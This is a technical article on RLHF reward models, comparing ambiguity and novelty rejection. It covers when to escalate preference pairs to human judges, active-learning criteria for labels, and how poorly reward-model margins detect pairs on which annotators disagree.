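# Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection: deciding which model outputs to send to human judges

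## Two reasons to withhold a verdict

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judges' comparisons to predict which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. Developers of language models use its scores in place of the judges because a language model writes more during training than people could read. Some of the reward model's predictions are much better than others, so a developer can have it abstain on the doubtful ones and let a person decide. The two reasons to abstain are that people may disagree about the answer (ambiguity) and that the input may be unlike anything in the training data (novelty).

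A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, and a judge decides which response is better. Suppose the prompt asks how to keep fresh basil from wilting. One pair, the length pair, has a correct one-sentence answer and a correct four-paragraph answer. The developers have shown many people pairs like this, and about half choose the short answer. Another pair, the transcript pair, has a plain paragraph and the same advice written as a mock court transcript. None of the people who labelled the training data saw a response like the transcript. In both pairs, the reward model gives each response a 50% chance of being judged better.

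For the length pair, 50% is a good estimate of opinion, but for the transcript pair it is an accident. Nobody has asked people to choose between the plain paragraph and the transcript, so nine in ten might pick the paragraph, or nine in ten might pick the transcript.

### Where the 50% comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) runs in a loop. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. The language model in training, called the policy, then goes through many small updates that make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers sample new responses from the updated policy, send some of them to people, and add the new comparisons to the reward model's data. Escalation means sending an item to a human judge instead of accepting the automatic verdict. Someone has to choose what to escalate in every round, and the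 choice gets harder as the policy's responses drift away from those that people compared at the start.

To turn scores into a probability, RLHF systems commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and their difference, r_A − r_B, is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a 50% predicted probability that A is preferred, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. If a share p of the annotator pool (the population of people whose judgments the reward model has to predict) prefers A, the margin that best fits their labels is ln(p/(1 − p)). An even split therefore trains the model toward a margin of 0, which is why it predicts 50% for the length pair.

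The data do not determine the court transcript's score, which only happens to be close to the plain paragraph's. Had it been 3 points higher, the formula would have given the transcript 95% based on just as little evidence. So a small margin can come from either ambiguity or novelty, and a large margin does not rule out novelty.

### A predictor and a rejector

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, define a model that can abstain as a pair (h, r). The predictor h maps an input x to an answer. The rejector r computes a number from the input, from the predictor's confidence, or from both, and a threshold on that number decides the outcome:

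m(x) = h(x) if the rejector accepts, and "reject" otherwise.

For a reward model, x is a preference pair and h(x) is the response with the higher score. A rule that abstains whenever the margin between the two scores is close to zero is a dependent rejector in the survey's terms, because it uses the predictor's output. A separated rejector uses only the input and filters out some items before they reach the predictor. A single model can also serve as both predictor and rejector, with "reject" as an extra answer.

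Abstaining leaves open who makes the final decision. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes plain abstention from handing the item to another model, handing it to a human expert, and telling the user how uncertain the prediction is. Escalation means handing the item to a human, which is usually the most expensive option.

The classical rule comes from C. K. Chow, whose best-known treatment of it is *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule rejects an input when the most probable class has a probability below 1 − t, for some threshold t. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves a lower error rate at the same rejection rate. Chow assumed that all the classes and their probabilities were known. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson dropped part of that assumption. According to Le Capitaine and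 Frélicot's *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (2012), Dubuisson and Masson were the first to put a threshold on the density of the data around the input. They named this distance rejection and contrasted it with ambiguity rejection of Chow's kind. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues established the names now in use, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

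An early application shows why one threshold is not enough. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) describes a program for monitoring converters on the road, built from measurements of a fresh converter and a badly aged one. The program called a converter good or bad only if the probability of that class exceeded 0.7, which is Chow's rule with t = 0.3. It also set a converter aside as unknown if the estimated density at its measurements fell below 0.02. The density rule was needed for converters in intermediate states of ageing, because training data on them would have been too expensive to collect.

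Chow's rule cannot detect novel inputs, because the class probabilities must sum to one however strange the input is. Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions with unit variance, centred on −1 and +1. At x = 0, each class has probability 0.5, and data are plentiful. At x = 10, there are practically no data, yet the class centred on +1 has a probability of more than 0.99999999 because the other centre is further away. Bradley–Terry probabilities have the same limitation, since the two responses' chances of being preferred sum to one whatever the responses are.

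### What falls under "ambiguity"

Hendrickx and colleagues derive the two kinds of rejection from a standard decomposition of the expected squared error at an input x:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is how much the true label varies when x stays the same. Bias is the gap between the true average label and the average prediction of models fitted to different possible training sets. Variance is how much those predictions differ from one training set to another. Ambiguity rejection applies where noise or bias is high, and novelty rejection applies where variance is high.

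Their example of novelty is a program that classifies stages of sleep and was trained only on data from adults. It was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% on children, and a separate outlier detector then rejected its predictions for most of the children. Children's sleep stages are no less definite than adults', but the program had no examples of them to learn from.

Ambiguity in this sense includes more than disagreement among people. It has at least three causes, each of which can keep a reward model's predicted preference at 50%.

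- The labels vary. People who read the same two responses, with the same information, want different things. This is the length pair.
- The input lacks something that the judges could see. Say the judges read a whole conversation and the reward model receives only the last message. With a beginner asking, every judge picks the long answer; with a chef asking, every judge picks the short one. The reward model gets identical inputs with opposite labels and learns 50%, although no two judges ever disagreed about a case.
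- The model class is too simple. Suppose everyone prefers 200 words to 20, and also 200 words to 2,000. A reward model whose score can only rise steadily or fall steadily with length cannot fit both preferences, and it may end up near a zero margin on pairs where the judges were unanimous.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) also lists errors in the training labels as a cause of ambiguity. For example, a judge may click the wrong button.

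Only the first item on the list produces a contested pair, meaning a preference pair on which the annotator pool stays split no matter how many votes are collected. The remedy for a missing conversation is a longer input, and the remedy for a rigid model is a more flexible one. A team that attributes every 50% to disagreement among people will therefore give up on some pairs that a few annotators would have judged unanimously.

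The survey describes its two scenarios as mutually exclusive, which seems to conflict with the decomposition, where noise and variance are separate terms of a sum and can both be large at once. If half of all readers love the court transcript and half hate it, the transcript pair is both unfamiliar to the reward model and contested among readers, and the model's 50% is correct by luck.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

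Statisticians make a similar distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the labels themselves. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model's estimate of the label distribution, and it is the only kind that more labels reduce. Hendrickx and colleagues use the example of an unfair coin. Before the first toss, nobody knows how unfair it is. After a thousand tosses, the bias is known to within a few percentage points, but the result of the next toss is still uncertain.

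Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, used this distinction to define a rule that abstains when the expected regret is high, rather than when the expected loss is high, as Chow's rule does. Regret is the learned predictor's loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor, which knows the true distribution. On an evenly split pair, even the best predictor is wrong half the time, so the regret is zero and the rule does not abstain.

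The two rules can make opposite decisions about the same input. In Franc and Paplham's running example, the inputs cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². The variance is therefore 2.66 at x = 0, where the data are densest, and 0.1 at x = −8, where a sample of ten points will almost never reach. At a rejection cost of 1, the noise-based rule, which takes the true distribution as known, abstains at 0 and predicts at −8. Epistemic uncertainty, computed from ten training points, is low near those points and grows with distance from them, so the regret-based rule favours predicting near 0, where the noise-based rule abstains.

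Uncertainty in predicted probabilities is usually measured in bits. Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty in a predicted label, aleatoric plus epistemic. Mutual information is the part we can expect a label to remove. It is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, and Franc and Paplham showed that measures of this type correspond to their regret. Both basil pairs have a predictive entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Suppose a developer trains many reward models on the same data. On the length pair, they all give 50%, so the mutual information is zero. On the transcript pair, half give 95% and half give 5%. The average is again 50%, but each model alone leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the remaining 0.71 bits are mutual information.

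Ambiguity corresponds roughly to aleatoric uncertainty and novelty to epistemic uncertainty, but the match is inexact in three ways.

Choosing a model class that is too simple reflects a kind of ignorance, so the resulting uncertainty is epistemic, but Hendrickx and colleagues count it as ambiguity. Ruggieri and Pugnana restrict ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty, tie novelty rejection to uncertainty about the model's parameters, and deal with a badly chosen model by switching to another one. Ruggieri and Pugnana's division works better for escalation, because a person can correctly judge a pair that an overly simple reward model gets wrong, but collecting more such judgments won't make that model fit.

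Missing inputs are a different problem. Uncertainty is "irreducible" only given the current inputs. In the example above, more labels will not separate the beginner from the chef, but the rest of the conversation would.

Unusual inputs are also not always predicted badly, and a density threshold takes no account of the predictor. A reward model trained on English data may score Portuguese answers quite well if it represents the two languages similarly, and it may do badly on a common type of prompt for which few people supplied labels. From here on, "unfamiliar output" means a policy response outside the region that the reward model's training data cover (the literature also says "out-of-distribution"). Whether the reward model misjudges such a response is an empirical question.

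Conformal prediction appears to yield both rejections from a single calculation. For each possible label, it measures how strange the example would be with that label, compares this with the strangeness of earlier examples, and keeps the label if more than a chosen fraction ε of the examples are at least as strange. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a set containing both labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection. How well this works depends on the measure of strangeness. If the measure uses only the reward margin, both basil pairs get the same set, because both have a margin of zero. They are both classed as ambiguous at a low ε and as novel at a high enough ε. To separate them, the measure must use information that the margin does not contain.

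### Two purposes of escalation

A developer may escalate a pair to get a better verdict on it now, or to get a label that will improve the reward model later. Research on rejection and learning to defer addresses the first aim, while a separate literature on active learning addresses the second. In learning to defer, as Ruggieri and Pugnana describe it, an item goes to the human expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. Consulting the expert can carry a penalty even when the answer is correct, and the expert is treated as a fixed black box that may be inconsistent. Active learning selects the examples that would improve the model most, so that it needs fewer of them.

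A vote that improves the verdict on an item doesn't always improve the reward model. If the model misjudges a pair because it isn't flexible enough, a vote improves the verdict but teaches the model very little. On a contested pair, there may be no better verdict to get, since one more vote mostly reveals one more person's taste. A vote on the transcript pair could improve both the verdict and the model, provided that more transcripts are coming.

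That condition matters because Hendrickx and colleagues give a reason not to label unfamiliar outputs. They write that outliers are of no interest in active learning, since knowing their labels does not improve the model. This seems right for a one-off oddity, where the label corrects one score in a region where no other output will ever fall. In RLHF, however, the policy keeps producing outputs. If court transcripts score well, training makes them more common, so a label on an early one is relevant to all the later ones.

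They also suggest combining the two fields by querying novelty rejections to discover new types of data and ambiguity rejections to adjust the decision boundary. Querying ambiguity rejections conflicts with the idea that labels on ambiguous pairs are wasted. Those labels are useful when the boundary is in the wrong place, but much less so when it is right and people are evenly divided along it.

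## What a human label adds in each case

A vote on the length pair costs a developer as much as a vote on the transcript pair, but it is usually worth less. How much less depends on whether the developer wants to improve the current verdict or a later reward model, and the two goals need separate calculations.

### A better verdict now

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as a choice between two losses: the classifier's loss if it answers, and the expert's loss if it passes the item on. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, include a charge c for every call to the expert. The rule with the lowest expected total is to escalate an item x when

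(model's expected loss at x) − (human's expected loss at x) ≥ c

If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the expected losses are error rates. Suppose a wrong verdict costs the developer $20 and a human judgment costs $2. Then c is 2/20 = 0.1, and escalating to a human is worth the cost when the human's error rate is at least 10 percentage points below the model's.

Many teams have a fixed number of judgments to spend and no explicit price per error. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, any cap on the share of escalated items corresponds to some value of c. These teams can therefore rank items by the expected drop in error and escalate from the top of the list until they reach the cap. Mistakes near the cut-off do little harm, because the loss from a wrong decision is only the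 gap between the drop in error and c.

The rule needs a definition of error, and there is no obvious one for a contested pair. One option is to count a verdict as wrong if it differs from what a randomly chosen member of the annotator pool would pick. On a pair split 55/45, a model that picks the majority answer is then wrong 45% of the time. If the developer instead pays one randomly chosen annotator to judge the pair, that annotator's verdict is wrong 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the time. Escalation therefore raises the error rate by 4.5 percentage points.

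Adding annotators does not make the panel's verdict more accurate than the model's. When labels split 55/45, a panel of nine reaches the majority answer only about 62% of the time, which gives an error rate of 48.8%. A panel of unlimited size would have an error rate of 45%, the same as the model's.

The same arithmetic works for any split. Let p be the share of the pool on the majority side and q the probability that the model picks that side. The model's error rate is p − q(2p − 1). A random annotator picks the majority side with probability p, so the annotator's error rate is p − p(2p − 1). The gain from asking one person is the difference:

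gain = (p − q)(2p − 1)

One person's label therefore helps only if the model is less likely than that person to choose the majority side. At a 55/45 split, even a model that chooses by coin toss gains only half a point from escalation, because the factor 2p − 1 is only 0.1. If the model always finds the majority, replacing its verdict with a single vote adds the most error at 75/25, where the increase is 12.5 points. The increase is smaller near an even split because neither side is much worse than the other.

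If the model is wrong 40% of the time on an unfamiliar output and a human is wrong 10% of the time, escalation lowers the error rate by 30 percentage points, three times the charge in the example above. These figures would fit the transcript pair if nine in ten people preferred the plain paragraph, the developer counted the majority's choice as correct, and the reward model picked that choice 60% of the time. If the developer instead counted a random person's choice as correct, the error rates on the same pair would be 42% for the model and 18% for a human, and the gain would be 24 points.

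A common shortcut is to escalate the outputs the model is least confident about. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied this shortcut in cascades, where a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one. It is optimal if the second judge is equally likely to err on every input, but it can fail badly if the labels are noisy. The small model has low confidence on inputs with random labels, so the cascade forwards all of them, even though the larger model also does no better than chance. Human error rates vary widely across preference pairs. Measured against a random member of the annotator pool, an annotator errs 9.5% of the time on a pair that splits the pool 95/5 and 50% of the time on one that splits it evenly.

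Escalating an ambiguous item can still help when the expert sees information that the classifier lacks, as Mozannar and Sontag allow. In the earlier case of the beginner and the chef, a judge who reads the whole conversation is almost never wrong, so escalation gains nearly 50 points. More generally, Soen and colleagues note that deferring on ambiguous items is useful where the ambiguity favours the expert.

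Novelty does not guarantee that a human label will help either. Suppose the policy starts writing 300-line proofs, some with a subtle gap, and hurried annotators misjudge 45% of them while the reward model misjudges 40%. The rule then keeps the reward model's judgment. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the comparison to several experts. When consulting them is free, the best decision-maker is the model or expert most likely to be right. For the proofs, that could be a mathematician whose time costs far more than $2.

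### A label that teaches

As training data, a vote is worth as much as it changes the reward model. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a score, which they called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). They start with the expected fall in uncertainty about the model's parameters θ once a label y arrives. Computing it directly would mean updating the model for every possible answer to every candidate question. But the expected fall equals the mutual information between y and θ, which is symmetric, so it is possible to work from the label's side instead:

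I(y; θ) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

H(y) is the predictive entropy of the label. The second term is the expected label entropy, which is the uncertainty about the label that would remain, on average, if someone revealed the true parameters. Rearranging gives the decomposition:

predictive entropy = expected label entropy + mutual information

The simplest example is one pair of responses, A and B, where the only unknown is the share of the judge pool that prefers A. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe a belief about that share. Under Beta(1,1), every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each vote for A adds one to the first number and each vote for B adds one to the second, so ten votes each way turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(11,11).

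Under both beliefs, the next vote has a 50% chance of going to A, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Under Beta(1,1), the true share could be 3% or 90%, and anyone who knew it could often predict the vote. The expected label entropy is 0.72 bits, so the vote provides the remaining 0.28 bits as information about the share. Under Beta(11,11), the share almost certainly lies between 30% and 70%. Knowing it would hardly help predict the vote, so the vote provides only 0.03 bits of information about the share.

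The values below, in bits, come from the closed formula for expected label entropy in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026). Every row starts from a uniform belief.

| Votes so far (A–B) | Predictive entropy | Expected label entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1–1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 5–5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
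| 10–10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 50–50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2–0 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 19–1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

A team that ranks pairs by predictive entropy would send the 10–10 pair to a judge before the 2–0 pair, although the next vote on the 2–0 pair should yield almost five times as much information. The first vote on a new pair yields about 9 times as many bits as the twenty-first vote on an evenly split one. If the developer cares instead about the squared error of the estimated share, the ratio is 59 by Lail's formula for the value of one label. The first vote moves the estimate from 50% to 67% or 33%, and the twenty-first moves it to 52% or 48%.

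According to Houlsby and colleagues, predictive entropy works as a selection rule in regression problems where the noise is the same at every input. The expected label entropy is then constant, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. In classification, the noise varies between inputs, and the rule tends to keep selecting points near the decision boundary. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues conclude in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that active learning should avoid inputs with high aleatoric but low epistemic uncertainty.

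Most pairs that a developer could escalate have no votes, so the evidence behind a prediction has to come from other pairs. Lail's model measures this evidence by treating an automatic judge's predicted split as a number of imaginary votes. A regression estimates that number from features such as the item's distance from labelled examples. A predicted even split that counts for 22 votes gives a belief of Beta(11,11) before anybody has voted, and one that counts for 2 gives Beta(1,1). The length pair resembles the 22-vote case because people have judged many pairs like it, while the transcript pair resembles the 2-vote case.

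Lail tested the decomposition on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. A language model read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to nearly complete. Lail then gave the method up to ten actual rolls per die. As rolls were added, the estimated epistemic part fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric part stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. Dice are an easier case than human labels because all the rolls of a die come from one fixed distribution, while the distribution of labels can shift as annotators tire and the pool of annotators changes.

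Before people vote on an unfamiliar output, nobody knows whether its uncertainty will turn out to be aleatoric or epistemic. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs from the training distribution. If ten people vote on the transcript pair and split five to five, it becomes an ordinary contested pair, and the next vote provides 0.06 bits of information.

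### The case for near-ties

The theory of experimental design seems to recommend the opposite policy. Its central quantity is Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of observations determines a model's parameters. Roughly speaking, the inverse of the total Fisher information is the variance of the estimates. Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. For one comparison under the Bradley–Terry model, the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives

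information = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where p is the probability that people prefer the first response and x is the difference between the two responses' features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50/50, 0.09 at 90/10 and 0.0475 at 95/5. With the same features, a vote on an even pair is therefore worth more than five votes on a 95/5 pair.

Human labels are more informative when the two responses are closely matched. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an uninformative pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about how strong either player is. If people split evenly between a clear answer with a small factual error and a muddled answer without one, the added clarity roughly offsets the error, and the reward model can apply that trade-off to other pairs. A 99/1 split would show only that one of the two matters much more.

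Zhao and Jun (2026) take this reasoning furthest in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Their simpler algorithm computes a confidence interval for the reward margin of every pair and queries the pair whose interval has to shrink most before it excludes zero. A pair with a wide interval that lies entirely above zero gets no label because its winner is already clear, so the algorithm would exempt some unfamiliar outputs from labelling. In their example of d independent pairs, one pair has a small margin ε and the rest have a margin of 1. The algorithm needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels to identify every winner, compared with d/ε² for a method that uses only the widths of the intervals.

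Because of the 1/ε² term, close splits take many votes to resolve, and resolving them gains little. Telling a 55/45 split from an even one with 95% confidence takes about 380 votes, and telling 51/49 from even takes about 9,600. At 51/49, choosing the majority side over the minority side raises agreement with a random person by only 2 percentage points. Zhao and Jun aim to name the winner of every pair correctly, which gives a 51/49 pair the same weight as a 99/1 pair. They also assume that no margin is exactly zero. On an exact tie, the interval would keep including zero, so the algorithm would use every remaining label on that pair once it had settled the others.

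### What the factor p(1 − p) leaves out

The formula for Fisher information has a second factor, x, and the value of a new comparison also depends on what earlier comparisons have measured. A standard criterion, D-optimality, chooses comparisons that make the determinant of the total information as large as possible. Shen and colleagues describe a version that includes past data. If M is the information already in hand, one more comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant by

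log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x)

The term xᵀM⁻¹x is the current variance of the estimated margin. It is large when earlier data contain little information about the features on which the two responses differ.

Suppose the length pair differs only in length and the transcript pair only in format, each by one unit. People have already judged 400 evenly split pairs like the length pair, which supply 400 × 0.25 = 100 units of information about the weight on length. The only information about the weight on format is a vague prior worth 1 unit. Suppose also that people would split 95/5 on the transcript pair. One more vote on the length pair would reduce the variance of the length weight by about 0.25%, while one vote on the transcript pair would reduce the variance of the format weight by about 4.5%. That percentage reduction is about 18 times as large, even though p(1 − p) is only about a fifth as large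 for the transcript pair.

The factor x also rules out some near-ties that predictive entropy would select. Two paraphrases of the same paragraph have almost identical features, so the reward model predicts 50% for them and selection by entropy would rank the pair at the top. But x is close to zero, so a vote would provide almost no information about any weight. The two D-optimal methods did best in Shen and colleagues' tests, ahead of entropy sampling.

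Optimal design has its own weakness with unfamiliar outputs, because the true p is unknown and in practice developers use the current reward model's estimate. If the reward model happens to score the court transcript 3 points above the plain paragraph, the pair's factor drops to 0.045. Mutual information avoids this problem if it averages over many plausible reward models, because some of them will score the paragraph higher.

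### One reward or several

The argument for labelling near-ties also assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model gives all annotators the same preference mechanism, so a 50/50 split means that the two responses are equally good and annotators are effectively choosing at random. Simulations often make the same assumption. For example, in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) recovered a single true ranking from noisy comparisons, and choosing pairs by entropy worked best until the noise became very high.

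When people split evenly over the length pair, half may consistently prefer short answers and half long ones, rather than each person choosing at random. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 in both cases, and another vote gives equally good evidence about the overall split. But if the preferences are consistent, the split doesn't measure quality, and the reward model can make mistakes when it generalizes from the split to other pairs.

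Suppose brevity is worth +2 reward points to half the judges and −2 to the other half, and all of them value factual accuracy at +2. On pairs that differ only in length, the votes split evenly, so the reward model gives length a weight of 0. On pairs that differ only in accuracy, 88% prefer the accurate response, and the model correctly gives accuracy a weight of 2. Now the policy produces a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. The reward model predicts that 88% of judges will prefer the short one, but only 74% do, because 98% of those who like brevity prefer it and the others split evenly. The model gives length no weight even though every judge cares about it, and a thousand more votes on pairs that differ only in length would leave that weight at 0.

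Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each annotator a reliability score, but it would not fix this example. The score multiplies the reward margin, so a careful annotator follows the shared ranking more closely than a careless one. As long as every score is positive, all the annotators still have the same favourite.

Pairwise votes may not reveal the groups at all. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, pairwise preferences alone do not identify the distribution of preferences behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed to do so. For example, in one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pairwise vote splits 50/50 in both populations, so anonymous votes cannot distinguish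 them, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of the people in the second. One full ranking from each of a few dozen people would distinguish them. In this example, so would a record of which person cast which votes.

A developer may therefore still learn more about a contested pair after additional anonymous votes stop being useful, by collecting a different kind of label, such as a ranking or the voter's reason.

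### Which labels are wasted

Some bits of information about a reward model are more useful than others. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each direction in the reward's parameters by how much an error in that direction would change the policy. For small errors, this weight is proportional to how much the policy's own responses to a prompt vary along that direction. If a share f of the responses are court transcripts, the weight on the transcript feature is proportional to f(1 − f). The weight is zero if the policy never writes transcripts, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a label on a one-off oddity is useless. It is about 16 times as large at f = 20% as at f = 1%.

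Large errors can make a rare style matter more than this weight suggests. In Du and colleagues' setting, the probability of a response is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. With τ = 1, a reward that is 3 points too high for transcripts in a rare style multiplies their odds by about 20 and raises their share from 1% to about 17%. A vote that corrects the score while their share is still 1% prevents this shift.

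The claim that contested pairs waste labels therefore holds only if earlier votes have already revealed the split or similar pairs make it predictable. A vote can be redundant for these reasons at any split. In the table, the next vote adds 0.03 bits on both the 19–1 pair and the 10–10 pair. Labelling a near-tie that nobody has labelled, in a region where the reward model has little data, can be as informative as labelling any other new pair.

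Spreading votes across pairs is therefore efficient. If all splits are considered equally likely at first, one vote on each of twenty unrelated new pairs should yield 5.6 bits in total, compared with about 1.7 bits from twenty votes on one new pair. But single votes can't show which pairs are contested, because a developer could see one vote for the short answer whether 55% or 95% of people prefer it. Direct evidence that a pair is contested requires at least two people who disagree, and a second vote on the same pair should yield 0.20 bits, compared with 0.28 for a first vote on a new pair.

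## Recognising pairs on which people disagree

Buying several votes on each of thousands of new pairs would cost too much, so a developer has to predict how people would split on most of them. To do this, the developer has to train a model on a smaller set of pairs that includes several people's individual votes on each pair.

### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released annotators' individual judgments for two datasets previously published only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues converted the gap between an annotator's two scores into a preference,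 counting a gap of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

A pair counts as divergent here if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

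Three to five votes are a small sample of the annotator pool, so the divergent group includes some lopsided pairs, and some contested pairs end up in the agreed group. Ignoring ties and strength of preference, four voters produce at least one dissent 34% of the time on a pair that splits the pool 90/10, and they are unanimous 12.5% of the time on a pair that splits it evenly.

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 divergent pairs in each dataset. Three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with Cohen's kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

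| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
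| Safety | Declining on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining on grounds of inability | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether there is a mistake and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so the length pair is a typical contested pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste or underspecified prompts, and that such factors influence more than 75% of cases. Errors contribute to about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements, and a more careful judge could settle some of those.

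The percentages are rough, because with a sample of 100 pairs a figure of 38% has a margin of error of almost ten points. Assigning causes by reading the pairs also involves some guesswork, since an annotator's careless vote on a pair whose responses differ in length looks just like a considered opinion about length.

### Small margins are a poor detector

An even split trains a Bradley–Terry model toward a margin of 0, so a small margin should indicate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, with reward models they had trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with two larger public ones. The divergent pairs came from the narrower group with significant preferences on both sides. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random divergent pair above a random agreed one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector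 scores 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork (27B parameters) | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron (70B parameters) | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
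| Mean and variance, graded votes | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The first four models give each response a single score, and all of them did slightly worse than chance at detecting divergence. For Nemotron, treating a large margin rather than a small one as the sign of disagreement would have worked better, giving an AUROC of 0.600, close to the best result on MultiPref.

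A small margin between a reward model's scores for two responses probably indicates that the responses are similar, not that people disagree about them. One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, put the two responses 1.57 points apart on pairs where annotators agreed, 0.86 points apart on pairs that most annotators called a tie, and 1.34 points apart on pairs with significant preferences on both sides. Responses that provoke strong opposite reactions usually differ in some obvious way, and the reward model scores one clearly higher than the other.

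Training on every vote instead of the majority verdict did not teach the models which pairs people disagree on. It mostly made them less confident about all pairs. On MultiPref pairs on which people agreed, the average predicted probability for the chosen response fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

The better figures in the table are still weak. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for divergent and agreed pairs, then at an AUROC of 0.648, a threshold that flags 20% of the agreed pairs catches only 38% of the divergent ones. In a set of 150 divergent pairs and 850 agreed ones, it would flag 57 divergent pairs and 170 agreed ones. About one in four flagged pairs would be divergent, compared with about one in seven if pairs were picked at random. Part of the shortfall comes from the small number of votes per pair, since even a detector given every pair's true split could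 not predict how a handful of people would vote.

A language model acting as judge is no better at recognising pairs on which people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave one the standard prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark and counted how often it named a winner. On MultiPref it did so for 73.8% of divergent pairs and 73.1% of pairs with an agreed preference. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, but it named a winner for 65.0% of the pairs with significant preferences on both sides. The judge also consistently favoured some kinds of response. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, and annotators were divided, it picked the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

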